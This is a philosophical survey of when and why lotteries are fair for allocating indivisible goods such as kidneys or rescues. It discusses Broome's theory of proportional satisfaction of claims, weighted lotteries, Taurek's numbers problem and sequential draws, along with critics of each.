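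Bradley and Stefánsson show that this condition is awkward for rank-dependent theories, a family of rivals to expected utility theory that Lara Buchak has defended. On these theories, a person values a gamble by taking the value of its worst outcome and adding the possible improvements, each multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability. A cautious person gives an improvement less weight than its probability. For example, if the weight is p², a half chance of a kidney is worth a quarter as much as a kidney. Two people's half chances are then worth half as much as a kidney in total, so a planner who adds up the value of people's prospects will give the kidney to one of them rather than toss the coin.

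She could still toss it if she were averse enough to inequality. But if Ann and Bob weigh chances in this way and value money in proportion to its amount, a toss for $100 is worth the same to each of them as $25 for certain. She would then have to prefer giving them $25 each to giving one $100 and the other nothing, even though that halves the total. Perhaps some egalitarians would, but probably not everyone who wants to toss a coin.

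Buchak's view that a planner who doesn't know people's attitudes to risk should be as cautious as is reasonable doesn't help. The planner would be equally cautious in estimating what a chance is worth to Ann and Bob and in judging the inequality between them, so the two figures would be the same. Other rank-dependent theorists overweight small probabilities and underweight larger ones. A planner who added up prospects this way might hold a lottery among three patients but give something up to avoid one between two, which makes little sense as a view about fairness. Rank-dependent theory also can't apply to the planner's own ranking of social prospects, since the theory implies State Dominance.

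Bradley and Stefánsson prefer a theory they call chance-sensitive utility, in which the value of a chance need not be proportional to its probability. They suggest that chances often have diminishing marginal value, so that going from no chance to a 10 per cent chance is worth more than going from 90 per cent to certainty. To take a simple case, suppose that a chance p of the kidney is worth √p, with a certain kidney worth 1. A half chance is then worth about 0.71. The toss gives two of these, a total of 1.41, while the gift gives one patient 1 and the other nothing. A planner who only wants to maximise the total will toss the coin. (This resembles the square-root example for Grant and colleagues' observer, but there the curve expressed the observer's concern about poor prospects. Here it measures what a chance is worth to the patient.)

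The assumption also has some support from outside the debate about fairness. In a case from Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red, with a known chance of one third, than on black, with a chance anywhere between zero and two thirds. The diminishing marginal value of chances explains this, because the possibility of a better chance doesn't make up for the possibility of a worse one. Bradley and Stefánsson need only add that the planner doesn't actively favour inequality. If she is also an egalitarian about goods, she has a further reason to equalise chances, which doesn't depend on their marginal value diminishing.

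The square root can't be right in general, though. If a hundred patients each have a 1 per cent chance of a single kidney, each chance is worth 0.1 and the total is 10. The planner would rather raffle one kidney among them than give kidneys to nine of them outright, even though eight more people would die. A less curved function avoids this. If a chance p is worth 1.1p − 0.1p², two half chances total 1.05, and the total for one kidney stays below 1.1 however many people enter the lottery. Bradley and Stefánsson admit that their theory may be too permissive without further constraints, and a limit on the value of small chances seems necessary.

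They also accept that a planner who maximises the total may use a biased coin if chances are worth more to some people than to others. They add that she will rarely know enough to do this, and that rewarding a taste for risk would encourage people to be less cautious.

### Helping the person more likely to die

Stefánsson's principle about survival chances doesn't require us to say how much a chance is worth. It is modelled on the Pigou–Dalton principle for well-being, which holds that it is better to give a benefit of fixed size to someone worse off than to someone better off. Suppose that two people will be equally well off if they survive, that their later chances of survival are the same, and that the death of either would affect others in the same way. If one has a survival chance of x and the other has a chance of y, and y + z is no more than x, then according to the principle it is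 better to add z to the lower chance than to the higher one.

Stefánsson gives an example in which Ahmed has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the year, Bogart has about a 67 per cent chance, and we can raise one of their chances by ten percentage points. The expected number of deaths is the same whichever we choose. Stefánsson thinks we should help Ahmed, because we can justify this to Bogart by saying that he is already more likely to live. We could not justify helping Bogart to Ahmed in a similar way.

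The principle supports tossing a coin for the kidney, since it is better to raise the second patient's chance from zero to a half than the first patient's from a half to one. With a further assumption about adding up benefits, it also supports rescuing a trapped miner over introducing safety measures for a hundred others. The rescue would raise the trapped miner's chance of survival from 0 to 98 per cent, while the safety measures would raise each of the other miners' chances from 98 to 98.98 per cent. As in the kidney case, the expected number of deaths is the same either way.

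Stefánsson considers making an exception where the extra chance would make someone certain to survive, but he doesn't build it into the principle. Doing so would seriously weaken the principle. Giving one patient the kidney outright makes that patient certain to survive, so the principle would no longer favour the toss.

As it stands, the principle conflicts with State Dominance. Stefánsson accepts this drawback but argues that we should give up State Dominance anyway, because it prevents a planner from respecting people's attitudes to risk. Suppose that Ann likes taking risks with her own well-being and Bell dislikes it. One of them must face an even gamble between 30 and 70, while the other gets 50 for certain.

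| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gambles | Ann 30, Bell 50 | Ann 70, Bell 50 |
| Bell gambles | Ann 50, Bell 30 | Ann 50, Bell 70 |

Both women prefer the first option. But in each state the two options contain the same levels of well-being with the names swapped, so an impartial planner who accepts State Dominance has to be indifferent between them.

Defenders of expected utility theory can question the numbers, because on their usual way of measuring well-being, if Ann prefers the gamble to a certain 50, its expected value for her must be more than 50. Stefánsson answers that we can measure well-being without gambles, by asking which of two exchanges a person would rather make, and that people can then be averse to risk in well-being itself. If he is right, State Dominance has an exception. Making another exception for Diamond's toss needs further argument, because letting Ann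 gamble gives both women what they want, whereas tossing the coin takes away one patient's certainty of getting a kidney to give the other a chance.

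## Broome's theory of fairness as proportional satisfaction of claims

Tossing a coin for the kidney takes away one patient's certainty to give the other a chance. Broome thinks this is worth doing because the hospital owes something to both patients. He developed this explanation in two 1984 papers, *Uncertainty and fairness* and *Selecting people randomly*, then in *Fairness* (1990) and *Weighing Goods*. It also fills a gap in his proposal to redescribe outcomes. Going without a kidney is a worse outcome for a patient who never had a chance only if denying him the chance was unfair, so Broome has to explain why it was.

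### What people are owed

Broome sorts the reasons for giving a good to one of several possible recipients into three kinds. *Fairness as comparative desert* (Wu 2022) gives an example of each. Suppose you win a laptop in a raffle and can give it to your son, who would enjoy playing games on it, or to your daughter, who would use it to design a game that her brother would enjoy too. Giving it to your daughter does more good, which is a reason of general benefit. Now suppose we are lost in a desert with one bottle of water, which I bought yesterday. You may not just take it from me. This is a side constraint, a reason that directly settles what someone may or may not do. Finally, suppose a seven-year-old and an eighteen-year-old survive a shipwreck with one life preserver between them. The younger child needs it more, and Broome would call this need a claim.

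A claim is a duty that someone owes to the person who would receive the good. If you give the laptop to your son, your daughter may be disappointed, but you didn't owe it to her. A claim also differs from a side constraint because it doesn't by itself settle what to do. If each of two patients had a side constraint in their favour, a doctor with one kidney would have to give it to both. If they have claims, she has to decide how to treat two claims when she can satisfy only one, and for Broome questions of fairness begin with that decision.

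Broome doesn't fully explain where claims come from. He mentions needs, rights and debts of gratitude, and otherwise relies on our ordinary understanding. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, points out that not every need creates a claim. If I need an onion for my dinner, I may have a claim on a neighbour I have helped, but hardly on anyone else. The theory also leaves open what people have a claim to. If patients have a claim to a reasonably long life, a young patient has a stronger claim to the kidney than an old one, but their ages may make no difference if they only have a claim to treatment.

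Broome argues against treating claims like any other reasons and giving the good to whoever has the most reason to receive it. In his example, a mission is so dangerous that whoever goes will probably die. The candidates are alike, except that one has talents that would help her carry out the mission better, though she would be no more likely to survive it. If we weigh up the reasons, everyone has the same reason to be left behind, so her talent decides the matter and we send her. Broome thinks this is unfair to her, because her claim to be left behind is as good as anyone else's. When we weigh the reasons, we count her claim at its full strength but do nothing to satisfy it. If the mission depended on her talent, Broome would accept sending her, but only because success would then matter more than the unfairness to her.

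### The rule of proportion

Broome instead holds that fairness requires us to satisfy people's claims in proportion to their strength. Equal claims should receive equal satisfaction and stronger claims more, but weaker claims should still receive some.

Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, apply Broome's theory to a debtor, Romeo, who owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. He has promised to repay both, so their claims are equally strong, though for different amounts. If he pays Abram 10 and Benvolio 30, he satisfies half of each claim, which seems fair. On Broome's theory this is perfectly fair, but so is paying them 5 and 15, which satisfies a quarter of each claim, and so is paying neither of them anything.

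This follows because the rule is purely comparative. It concerns only how well one person's claim is satisfied compared with another's, and the claims of two people who get nothing are satisfied equally. Broome accepts this consequence, but he doesn't think Romeo may keep the money. He holds that claims also create a separate requirement to satisfy them, which belongs to morality in general and not to fairness. Piller illustrates this with a choice between satisfying everyone's equal claims and satisfying nobody's. Neither option is fairer, but we obviously ought to satisfy everyone's claims.

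### One kidney and two equal patients

In the hospital case, the two patients have equal claims, and the doctor can't give each half a kidney. The only way to satisfy their claims equally in outcome is to give the kidney to nobody. If she tosses a coin, she gives them equal chances, although only one will get the kidney. Broome describes the chance as "a sort of surrogate satisfaction" of a person's claim, meaning that it partly stands in for the good.

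| | Equal outcomes | Equal chances | Someone lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the kidney | Yes | Yes | No |
| Toss a coin | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give it to patient 1 | No | No | Yes |

Discarding the kidney is therefore the fairest option, the toss is less fair and the gift is the least fair. But discarding it wastes a life that either of the other options would save. The toss is fairer than the gift and saves as many people, so it is better overall. It is also better than discarding the kidney if, as nearly everyone will agree, a life matters more than the unfairness of saving only one of two people with equal claims.

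Simple arithmetic makes the comparison clearer, although Broome doesn't believe any formula can replace judgement here. Let b be the benefit of saving one patient, u the unfairness of saving one and not the other, and c the unfairness of giving one patient every chance and the other none. If discarding the kidney scores 0, the toss scores b − u and the gift scores b − u − c. The toss is better than the gift whenever c is more than zero, and better than discarding the kidney whenever b is more than u.

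In Diamond's terms, c is the value of a fair shake. Harsanyi's planner sets c at zero, so she is indifferent between tossing a coin for the good and giving it outright to one person.

There is some dispute about what Broome means by surrogate satisfaction. On one account, which Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager put forward in 1988, a lottery divides an indivisible good by dividing the chance of getting it, so two patients with half a chance each have equal shares. Piller objects that this does not really divide the good. When you cut a cake in half and hand out the halves, nothing is left over, but after a doctor has given two patients half a chance each of getting a kidney, there is still a whole kidney, and one of them will get it.

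Several critics have attributed this account to Broome, but Piller thinks they have misread him. On Piller's reading, the chance need not be a good. A doctor can treat patients equally or unequally both in who gets the kidney and in what chance she gives them. Tossing a coin meets the requirement of fairness with respect to the patients' chances but fails it with respect to who gets the kidney.

This correction is helpful, but we still need to say why chances matter. A doctor can also treat her patients equally by writing their names in letters of the same size, and nobody thinks this makes up for anything. Broome says that a lottery makes things fairer only if a chance of the good counts as surrogate satisfaction of a claim. It is hard to see why a chance should count if it does nothing for the patient who has it.

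### When one patient would benefit slightly more

Real patients are rarely equal in every respect. In one of Wu's cases, Karl and Carla are the same age and both need the only available kidney, but Carla would live three days longer with it than Karl. A rule of maximising benefit would give Carla the kidney outright. Wu thinks, as many people will, that three extra days are too little to justify denying Karl any chance of getting it.

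Let d be the extra benefit to Carla, and assume for now that it doesn't strengthen her claim. Giving her the kidney outright now scores b + d − u − c. A coin toss has an even chance of producing the extra benefit, so it scores b + d/2 − u. The toss is better if c is more than d/2, that is, if equal chances are worth more than a day and a half of life.

In another of Wu's cases, Larry is in his late eighties and would gain one month, while Mary is in her early twenties and would gain nineteen years. Tossing a coin would lose an average of almost nine and a half years of life compared with choosing Mary. Even someone who cares a great deal about equal chances can accept that Larry has a claim and that passing him over is somewhat unfair, but still think that so large a benefit outweighs the unfairness.

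In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, because it gives all six the same chance. But he thinks you should save the five without tossing a coin, because the greater good overrides fairness. Tossing would save three people on average, two fewer than saving the five. His *Fairness versus doing the most good* (1994) examines the same conflict in medical rationing, using Oregon's health plan and its treatment of disabilities as the example.

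A lottery can also be a mistake because the benefit is too small. Piller imagines two children who can't agree on a family outing. Their parents offer to draw lots, but each child would rather stay at home than watch the other win. Piller thinks that, on Broome's theory, they have a valid point, since staying at home treats them perfectly equally and all they lose is an outing. Two rival firms might likewise prefer that a government scrap a subsidy rather than raffle it. In the notation above, u is greater than b in both cases.

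There are also many choices where a lottery has nothing to do with fairness. You might toss a coin to choose between two restaurants, but you don't owe the restaurants equal treatment. If you owe money to two people and could pay them both in full, underpaying one of them is unfair even if you toss a coin to decide which. So lotteries are appropriate for goods that we can't divide and that we owe, in some sense, to each of the candidates.

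The extra benefit may also make Carla's claim stronger than Karl's. The doctor then has a further reason to give her the kidney, because it would be more unfair if Karl won than if she did. Broome still thinks a lottery can be right if the difference between the claims is small. *Selecting people randomly* imagines two equally needy people who should each have a 50 per cent chance of getting some food. If one of them becomes very slightly less needy, Broome finds it implausible that this person should now have no chance. Ideally, each person's chance would match the strength of their claim, but even a fair coin may be fairer than simply giving the food to the person with the slightly stronger claim.

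### Lazenby on unequal claims

Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, thinks Broome is wrong to make this trade. He agrees that a chance gives some surrogate satisfaction, but argues that the fairness of a lottery is "lexically posterior" to fairness in outcome, meaning that it matters only when the options are equally fair in outcome.

This changes nothing when the patients' claims are exactly equal. Saving only patient 1 is as unfair as saving only patient 2, so the doctor can use equal chances to break the tie, and should toss the coin. But if Carla's claim is even slightly stronger than Karl's, giving her the kidney is fairer in outcome than giving it to Karl. As Lazenby points out, any lottery Karl might win has a lower expected fairness in outcome than choosing Carla. So the doctor should choose Carla.

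Piller reports Broome's reply to views like this. If we used lotteries only when claims were exactly equal, any difference between claims would outweigh the fairness that a lottery provides, and Broome thinks fairness is too important for that. Piller likes this argument but admits that it begs the question against critics who see nothing fair about a lottery between unequal claims. Lazenby can't easily make this objection, because he accepts that lotteries contribute to fairness. Since we trade off two things that both matter in most other areas of ethics, he needs to explain why this contribution, however large, can never make up for the smallest unfairness in outcome.

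Of the criticisms considered here, this one most weakens the case for lotteries. Claims are rarely exactly equal, so if Lazenby is right, Diamond's preference for the toss is correct but we can almost never act on it. But how rarely claims are equal depends on how finely we measure them. Piller notes that we don't think every difference in benefit affects the strength of a claim; a cheerful person, for instance, has no stronger claim than a gloomy one. If three extra days don't affect Carla's claim either, she and Karl have equal claims, and even on Lazenby's view a coin toss would be the fairer way to choose between them.

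Lazenby also defends surrogate satisfaction against philosophers who think that lotteries only express people's equal status. Suppose a doctor gave one patient a chance of treatment yesterday, the patient lost, and today she has one more chance to hand out. It seems that she should give it to somebody else, other things being equal. This makes sense if the patient who lost has already received something, but it is hard to explain if a losing chance is worth nothing. *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* (Le Blevennec 2023) discusses a similar criticism by Gerard Vong, who holds that Broome's lotteries are unfair when choices extend over time.

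### Saunders on leaving every claim unmet

Other critics attack the comparative part of the theory. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, argues that fairness itself requires us to satisfy people's claims, not just to satisfy them equally relative to one another's. Brad Hooker has made the same objection with an example. I owe Gertrude and Harold £10 each, but I have only £10, and I burn it. On Broome's theory I have been perfectly fair to them both. Hooker thinks I have been unfair to both, and that fairness required me to pay them £5 each.

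Piller gives a case even more awkward for Broome. A teacher marks essays by rolling dice, which is quick and produces a sensible distribution of marks. The students all have the same claim to proper marking and all get the same treatment, but few would agree that this was fair.

Piller defends Broome by distinguishing unfairness from other wrongs. The teacher fails the students by not giving their work proper attention, but doesn't treat any of them worse than the others. Sidney Morgenbesser, a Columbia philosopher whom the police beat during the 1968 protests, reportedly said the beating was unjust but not unfair, because they beat everyone. We understand the joke, so we must have some comparative notion of fairness, and Piller doesn't much mind if others also use the word for something else.

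Wu also defends the rule of proportion against Hooker, by comparing fairness to a kind of desert. Suppose the minimum sentence for pickpocketing is three months, but a judge gives Alex one month and Beth two. Beth can complain that Alex got a lighter sentence for the same crime, but not that her own sentence is longer than she deserves, because it is shorter. Complaints about what we deserve compared with others therefore differ from complaints about what we deserve in itself, and Wu identifies fairness with the comparative kind. Gertrude's complaint about her unpaid £10 would be the same if Harold had never existed, which suggests that it isn't about fairness in this sense.

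Another of Wu's examples is less persuasive. Two basket weavers trade their baskets for grain, but a storm has ruined the harvest and each gets half the usual amount. Both get less than they deserve, and Wu sees no unfairness. But nobody could have given them more. If the farmers had a full harvest and left half of it to rot, both weavers would have a serious complaint and could naturally call it unfair.

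Wintein and Heilmann try to accommodate each side. In their theory, someone with an absolute claim should receive the whole amount, whatever claims other people have. Abram has an absolute claim to his 20. Other claims are only to a share. Suppose Anna works one day a week on a joint project, Beta works three, and the project is worth 20. Anna has no complaint if she gets 5, but she and Beta together have an absolute claim to the whole 20. Wintein and Heilmann think fairness requires satisfying absolute claims as far as possible and individual claims in proportion to their strength. If these conflict, absolute claims take priority. Romeo therefore has to pay 10 and 30, and it would be unfair for him to pay 5 and 15 or nothing.

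Saunders's objection leaves the case for the coin toss intact. The toss and the gift both use the kidney, so a requirement to satisfy claims doesn't favour either, and the toss still treats the patients more equally. The toss might even be easier to defend if we don't have to say that throwing the kidney away would be fairer still. But the objection weakens Broome's main argument for his theory, which is that he knows of no other that explains the value of lotteries equally well. A theory that adds a requirement to satisfy claims can explain the toss in much the same way.

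### Tomlin on where claims come from

In Broome's theory, people already have claims, and fairness concerns how we treat those claims. Tomlin (2012) argues in *On Fairness and Claims* that this has surprising consequences. Fairness couldn't help determine who should have claims, or guide us in distributing goods that we don't owe to anyone. Nobody could have a claim to fair treatment, and treating people unfairly wouldn't wrong them.

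One of his examples is a divorced father who takes one daughter to the zoo and leaves her younger sister behind. He doesn't take the girl next door either, but only his own younger daughter seems to have a grievance. To explain the difference, we need a claim that she has and the girl next door lacks. It can't be a claim to whatever would be good for her, because the girl next door would enjoy the zoo too. Tomlin suggests that the younger daughter has either a claim to certain things her sister gets, based on the value of equality, or a claim to fair treatment. Either way, fairness or something very close to it is the source of her claim, but Broome needs the claim to exist before fairness applies.

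Broome holds that unfairness wrongs someone. In *Weighing Goods*, as Tomlin quotes him, he calls unfairness "plainly an individual harm". If a claim is a duty owed to a particular person, and we satisfy it less than in proportion to its strength, that person suffers the unfairness. But the doctor's duty to patient 2 is to provide treatment, and she fails to provide it whether she gives the kidney to patient 1 outright or patient 2 loses a coin toss. Giving it outright is worse because it leaves patient 2 with no chance. To say that this wrongs him, Broome seems to need a further duty to treat him fairly.

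Wu reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two cases. In the first, I have two lottery tickets to donate, and I give both to Oxfam and neither to Care, another charity. It would be odd for Care to complain of unfairness. In the second, a doctor has one pill and two equally sick patients, and gives it to one of them without tossing a coin. The other patient does have a complaint. Wu thinks this is because doctors have a duty to treat their patients fairly, while donors have no such duty to charities, and that Broome's theory gives no way to distinguish the two cases. This seems too harsh, since Broome can say that I owe Care nothing, so it has no claim to a ticket. But that reply depends on a judgement about who owes what to whom, which his theory doesn't supply.

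If Tomlin and Wu are right, we have misunderstood where the patients' claims come from, but the doctor should still toss the coin. Each patient may have a claim to the kidney or to fair treatment from the doctor, and either claim would be a reason not to leave one of them without a chance. The objections matter more when it's unclear what people owe each other, for instance when a company creates a risk it could have avoided. We can't use Broome's rule to decide whether equal chances of harm are enough in such a case unless we already know whether the people at risk had a claim not to be exposed at all.

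## How large each person's chance should be

On Broome's theory, equal chances are fair only when people's claims are equally strong. Suppose one patient will die without a drug and another will lose a finger. Both have claims to it, but tossing a coin would treat those claims as equal. Broome's rule of proportion calls instead for a weighted lottery, in which each person's chance matches the strength of their claim. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, writes this as a formula. If S(A) is the strength of A's claim, then

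A's chance = S(A) / (S(A) + the strengths of all the other claims).

Claims of strength 3 and 1 therefore get chances of 75 and 25 per cent. We could run the lottery by putting three tickets for the person with the stronger claim and one for the other person into a hat. Each additional person with a claim of strength 1 would add one ticket.

| Weaker claimants | Chance of the strongest claimant | Chance of each weaker claimant |
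|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 50% | 16.7% |
| 9 | 25% | 8.3% |
| 27 | 10% | 3.3% |

The strongest claimant always has three times the chance of any one rival, but with 27 rivals she loses nine times out of ten.

This is harder to accept when the weaker claims are trivial. Vong (2015), in *Fairness, Benefiting by Lottery and the Chancy Satisfaction of Moral Claims*, thinks it absurd to hold any lottery between a patient who will die without a medicine and one who has a mild headache. Under strict proportionality, the person with the headache gets a tiny chance. If the dying patient's claim is ten thousand times as strong, ten thousand people with headaches together have a 50% chance of getting the medicine instead of her. Broome can say that saving a life matters more than fairness here, but it is odd that fairness should favour a lottery at all.

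### Measuring the claims

It also isn't obvious how to set the chances in a weighted lottery. Sharadin discusses an objection by James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood, who imagine a dose of medicine that is useless if divided. Without it, Ann will die and Bryant will lose a finger. Ann's claim is much stronger, but to set the chances we need to know how much stronger. In another case, Ann's rival is Charles, who will lose an arm without the medicine. Charles should have a better chance than Bryant, but Kirkpatrick and Eastwood see no accurate way to calculate how much more an arm should count than a finger. Since fairness can't require the impossible or nearly impossible, they doubt it can require us to calculate these chances.

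Sharadin replies that we only need to know how strong the claims are relative to each other. If Ann and Amy will both die without the medicine, we can give both their claims the same number, whatever it is, and the formula gives each a half chance. He also points out that the objection would count equally against dividing grain in proportion to claims, a method that even critics of weighted lotteries accept.

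Sharadin's main reply is that Kirkpatrick and Eastwood have confused what fairness requires with the conditions we need in order to comply. He draws a comparison with Bayes's rule, which tells us how to revise our degrees of confidence when we get new evidence. To follow it exactly, you would have to know precisely how confident you were beforehand, and hardly anyone does. We respond by looking for rough methods that come close to the rule, rather than concluding that it is wrong. Sharadin thinks we could do the same for fairness if we really couldn't measure claims.

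This answers the objection as Kirkpatrick and Eastwood put it, but it doesn't tell the doctor how large each person's chance should be. Someone who gives the medicine to the person with the strongest claim only has to rank the claims, not measure them. Sharadin replies that every plausible theory must measure claims anyway, to divide goods like grain. That is true, but it is little help to a transplant surgeon, who doesn't divide organs among patients.

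There may also be no truth about the relative strength of some claims, as Vong allows and as Parfit has suggested about some reasons. If there is no fact about how many fingers an arm is worth, a rough method has nothing to approximate. Broome's best defence is probably that he never meant "proportion" very precisely. A range of lotteries could then be acceptable, as long as Ann has a much better chance than Bryant and Charles has a somewhat better chance than Bryant. Small errors would matter less than large ones. Vong (2017) proposes a way to measure how unfair it is to give someone, say, a 40 per cent chance when 50 per cent would be fairest.

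### Why in proportion?

Even if the strength of each person's claim can be given an exact number, we might ask why their chances should be proportional to those numbers. One way to find out is to work out what a planner would have to care about to choose proportional chances. Suppose the good is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Bryant, going without it is worth 0, and the strength of a claim is just the size of the benefit. If Ann's chance is p, her expected benefit is 3p and Bryant's is 1 − p. Planners who combine these two figures in different ways will choose different lotteries.

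| What the planner maximises | Ann's chance | Bryant's chance | Total expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of expected benefits | 100% | 0% | 3 |
| The sum of their square roots | 75% | 25% | 2.5 |
| Their product | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| The smaller of the two | 25% | 75% | 1.5 |

The utilitarian in the top row gives Ann the good outright. The planner in the second row maximises √(3p) + √(1 − p), where p is Ann's chance. This sum is about 1.73 if Ann gets the good for certain, 1.93 if a fair coin decides, and 2 if she has a 75 per cent chance. For any benefits a to Ann and b to the other person, the sum of the square roots is highest when Ann's chance is a/(a + b). So Grant and colleagues' observer would choose Broome's proportions if she applied the square root to people's expected benefits.

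Proportional chances therefore look like one possible compromise between doing the most good and treating people equally. A planner who is slightly less averse to unequal prospects will give Ann more than a 75 per cent chance, and one who is slightly more averse will give her less. The planner in the bottom row equalises expected benefits and so gives the better chance to the person who needs the good less, which hardly anyone would call fair. Ex ante egalitarians should therefore be wary of assuming that equal prospects mean fair chances when stakes differ. Broome avoids this result because he starts from claims, and a stronger claim is a reason for a better chance.

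### One person or five

Chances can also differ when everyone's claim is equally strong but the rescuer can save some people together. Suppose one person is stranded on one island and five on another, and a ship can reach only one island in time.

| Procedure | Chance of the one | Chance of each of the five | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Lottery proportional to numbers | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4.33 |
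| Save the five | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The case for the coin comes from the philosopher John Taurek, who asked in 1977 whether the numbers should count. *Taurek, numbers and probabilities* (Lawlor 2006) describes his original example, in which a man called David needs the whole of a drug to survive and five other people need only a fifth of it each. Taurek argued that none of the five would lose more than David would. Saving the five is better for them and saving David is better for him, but Taurek denied that either is simply better. So he would toss a coin to give all six the same chance. *Save the Five* notes that he would do this even with fifty people against David, although he never quite said that we must. With fifty against one, the coin saves 25.5 people on average, about half the number we could save for certain.

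Broome would save the five but still calls tossing a coin fair. T. M. Scanlon objects to the toss itself. As a contractualist, he judges principles by whether anyone could reasonably reject them. Suppose we are about to toss a coin between A and B and then notice C beside B. If we go ahead with the toss, C can complain that we are deciding as if she weren't there.

The proportional lottery meets this complaint. It gives each of the six an equal share of the chances and lets the five pool theirs, because the ship can save them together. Saunders points out in *A Defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases* that every additional person then changes the groups' chances. With one person on each side, each has a 50 per cent chance. A second person raises their group's chance to 67 per cent, and a third raises it to 75 per cent. If someone then joins the smaller group, the larger group's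 chance falls to 60 per cent. By contrast, if we always save the larger group, the second person in a group of two against three doesn't change either group's chance, and could make the same complaint as C.

Iwao Hirose has questioned the pooling of chances. Suppose we can save either A alone or B and C together. If we draw lots for whom to leave behind, and people who are together share their chances of being left, A will be saved two times out of three. Saunders answers with a lottery that eliminates people one at a time. If we draw A first, we save B and C. If we draw B first, we draw again between A and C, and if C survives that draw we save B too, since we are going there anyway. A is saved only if we draw both B and C before her, which has a probability of one third. With five people against one, the same procedure gives the one person a chance of one sixth.

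This is a good answer to Hirose, but it doesn't explain why we should accept fewer survivors. On average, the proportional lottery saves two thirds of a person fewer than going straight to the bigger island. Scanlon accepts that such a lottery gives each person weight but still sees no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck" by holding one.

### Whether chance has already decided

Saunders reads Scanlon's metaphor as assuming that someone has already shuffled. If pure luck determined who ended up on which island, everyone had a five in six chance of being among the five, so a policy of saving the larger group gave each person an 83 per cent chance of survival beforehand. The proportional lottery gave each person 72 per cent, and the coin 50 per cent. All six would have agreed to the policy of saving the larger group. Walden argues similarly in *The Aid That Leaves Something to Chance* that if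 fairness supports a coin toss, it equally supports treating the original arrangement of people as a kind of lottery.

*Save the Five* turns this thought into an argument against Taurek that doesn't assume numbers matter. Yesterday somebody rolled a die to decide which of six numbered people would go to the small island, but we don't know the result. Imagine that we could choose a separate rule for each person:

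- save this person only if the die showed their number
- save this person only if it showed a different number

The second rule raises a person's chance from one in six to five in six, and choosing it for one person affects nobody else, so it seems wrong to deny it to anyone. But choosing it for all six means sending the ship to the bigger island.

A follower of Taurek can reply that a real ship offers two options, while the six separate rules offer sixty-four. Some of the other sixty-two have a chance of saving all six people, and a contractualist who looks only at the final outcome may prefer one of those. *Save the Five* argues that it would be strange if we had to save the five when these extra options exist but not when they are missing. This seems right, so the argument succeeds when nobody knows who is where.

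This argument is less convincing once people's positions are known. Saunders imagines that David is a fisherman who always goes out alone, while the others are pleasure trippers who always sail together, so David never had a chance of being in the larger group. *Save the Five* still claims to cover rescues of strangers, but a rescuer's ignorance of who is on which island doesn't give the person there a real chance, just as Harsanyi's observer didn't give person 2 one. A better answer to David is that he may also need rescuing from a fire or a disease, where he is as likely as anyone to be in the larger group. If the policy covers all such emergencies, he probably gains from it over his life, although someone who is usually alone in danger would not.

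Lotteries become harder to design when the groups overlap. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, contrast the comparative fairness that Broome's rule describes with absolute fairness, which concerns how many claims we satisfy. In their six-person case, we can save either any three of the first four people or the other two. If each person counts equally, the pair gets a chance of two sixths. The four possible trios share the remaining four sixths, so each gets one sixth. The pair is then twice as likely to be saved as any particular trio, despite being smaller.

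Tank and colleagues conclude that a weighted lottery needn't always give a larger group a better chance than a smaller one. They suggest measuring absolute fairness as the expected number of people saved divided by the largest number we could save. In the two-island case, a coin toss scores 0.6, a proportional lottery scores 0.87, and saving the five scores 1.

The measure also helps to compare weighted lotteries. Suppose we can save either half of a group of a thousand people, or any two of them. Jens Timmermann's lottery draws one name at a time and saves everyone it can along with those drawn. It is slightly more likely to save two people than five hundred, because the second name is slightly more likely to come from the other half than from the same half as the first. Vong's lottery saves five hundred about two times in three. But if we can save any three people instead of any two, it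 saves five hundred only about one time in four. Anyone who holds such a lottery because each person deserves a chance has to accept that hundreds more people may die as a result.

### When a second draw follows the first

All these procedures assume that everyone is present before the draw. Le Blevennec discusses a case of Vong's in which two sailors, A and B, fall overboard and the ship has only one buoy. The captain draws lots and B wins, but C and D fall in before the captain can throw the buoy.

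On Vong's reading of Broome, A has already had surrogate satisfaction of his claim and drops out, while the captain draws again among the other three. B then has to win twice. Over both draws, A and B each have a chance of one sixth, while C and D each have one third. Those who fall in later therefore have a better chance, although when they fall in has nothing to do with anyone's claim.

On Vong's solution, the dual structure view, each sailor has a procedural claim to a fair chance, which a fair lottery satisfies, and a benefit claim to be saved, which only rescue satisfies. A sailor who loses a draw therefore still has a benefit claim. When C and D fall in, the old draw is no longer a fair procedure for the people who now need the buoy. The captain should ignore its result and draw again among all four, giving each a one-quarter chance.

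Broome objects that this ignores B's win. A, who lost to B, might now win the second draw and take the buoy. Le Blevennec adds that if more sailors keep falling in, B could win every draw except the last and still drown.

Vong answers with another example. B wins a draw for a defective buoy, which would save him but cause him a lot of stress. The captain then finds a good buoy, throws it to B, and throws the defective one to A. It would be absurd for B to complain that he didn't get the buoy he won, so Vong concludes that winning a draw gives a person a claim to be rescued, but not to a particular buoy.

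Le Blevennec thinks B doesn't complain because he gained from the exchange. If B had won the good buoy and the captain had thrown him the defective one, B could reasonably ask why A got the buoy that B had won. This shows that Vong's example proves little, but it may not show that B has a claim to a specific buoy, because he may be complaining about the stress. A choice between a red buoy and an equally good blue one is a better test. Le Blevennec accepts that B has some claim to the red buoy if he won it, though she thinks the claim is too trivial to matter in practice. Many people will think he has no claim to it at all.

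Her own proposal, which builds on a suggestion of Broome's, doesn't depend much on this. A stays out of the second draw and B inherits the chance A would have had, so B has a half chance and C and D have a quarter each. Since B had only a half chance of winning the first draw, all four have an overall chance of one quarter. If B wins again and a fifth sailor falls in, B gets a four-fifths chance against the newcomer's one fifth, and everyone's overall chance is one fifth. In general, if n people have already taken part and one more arrives, the current winner should get a chance of n/(n + 1). This rule removes the advantage of falling in late while still rewarding B for winning.

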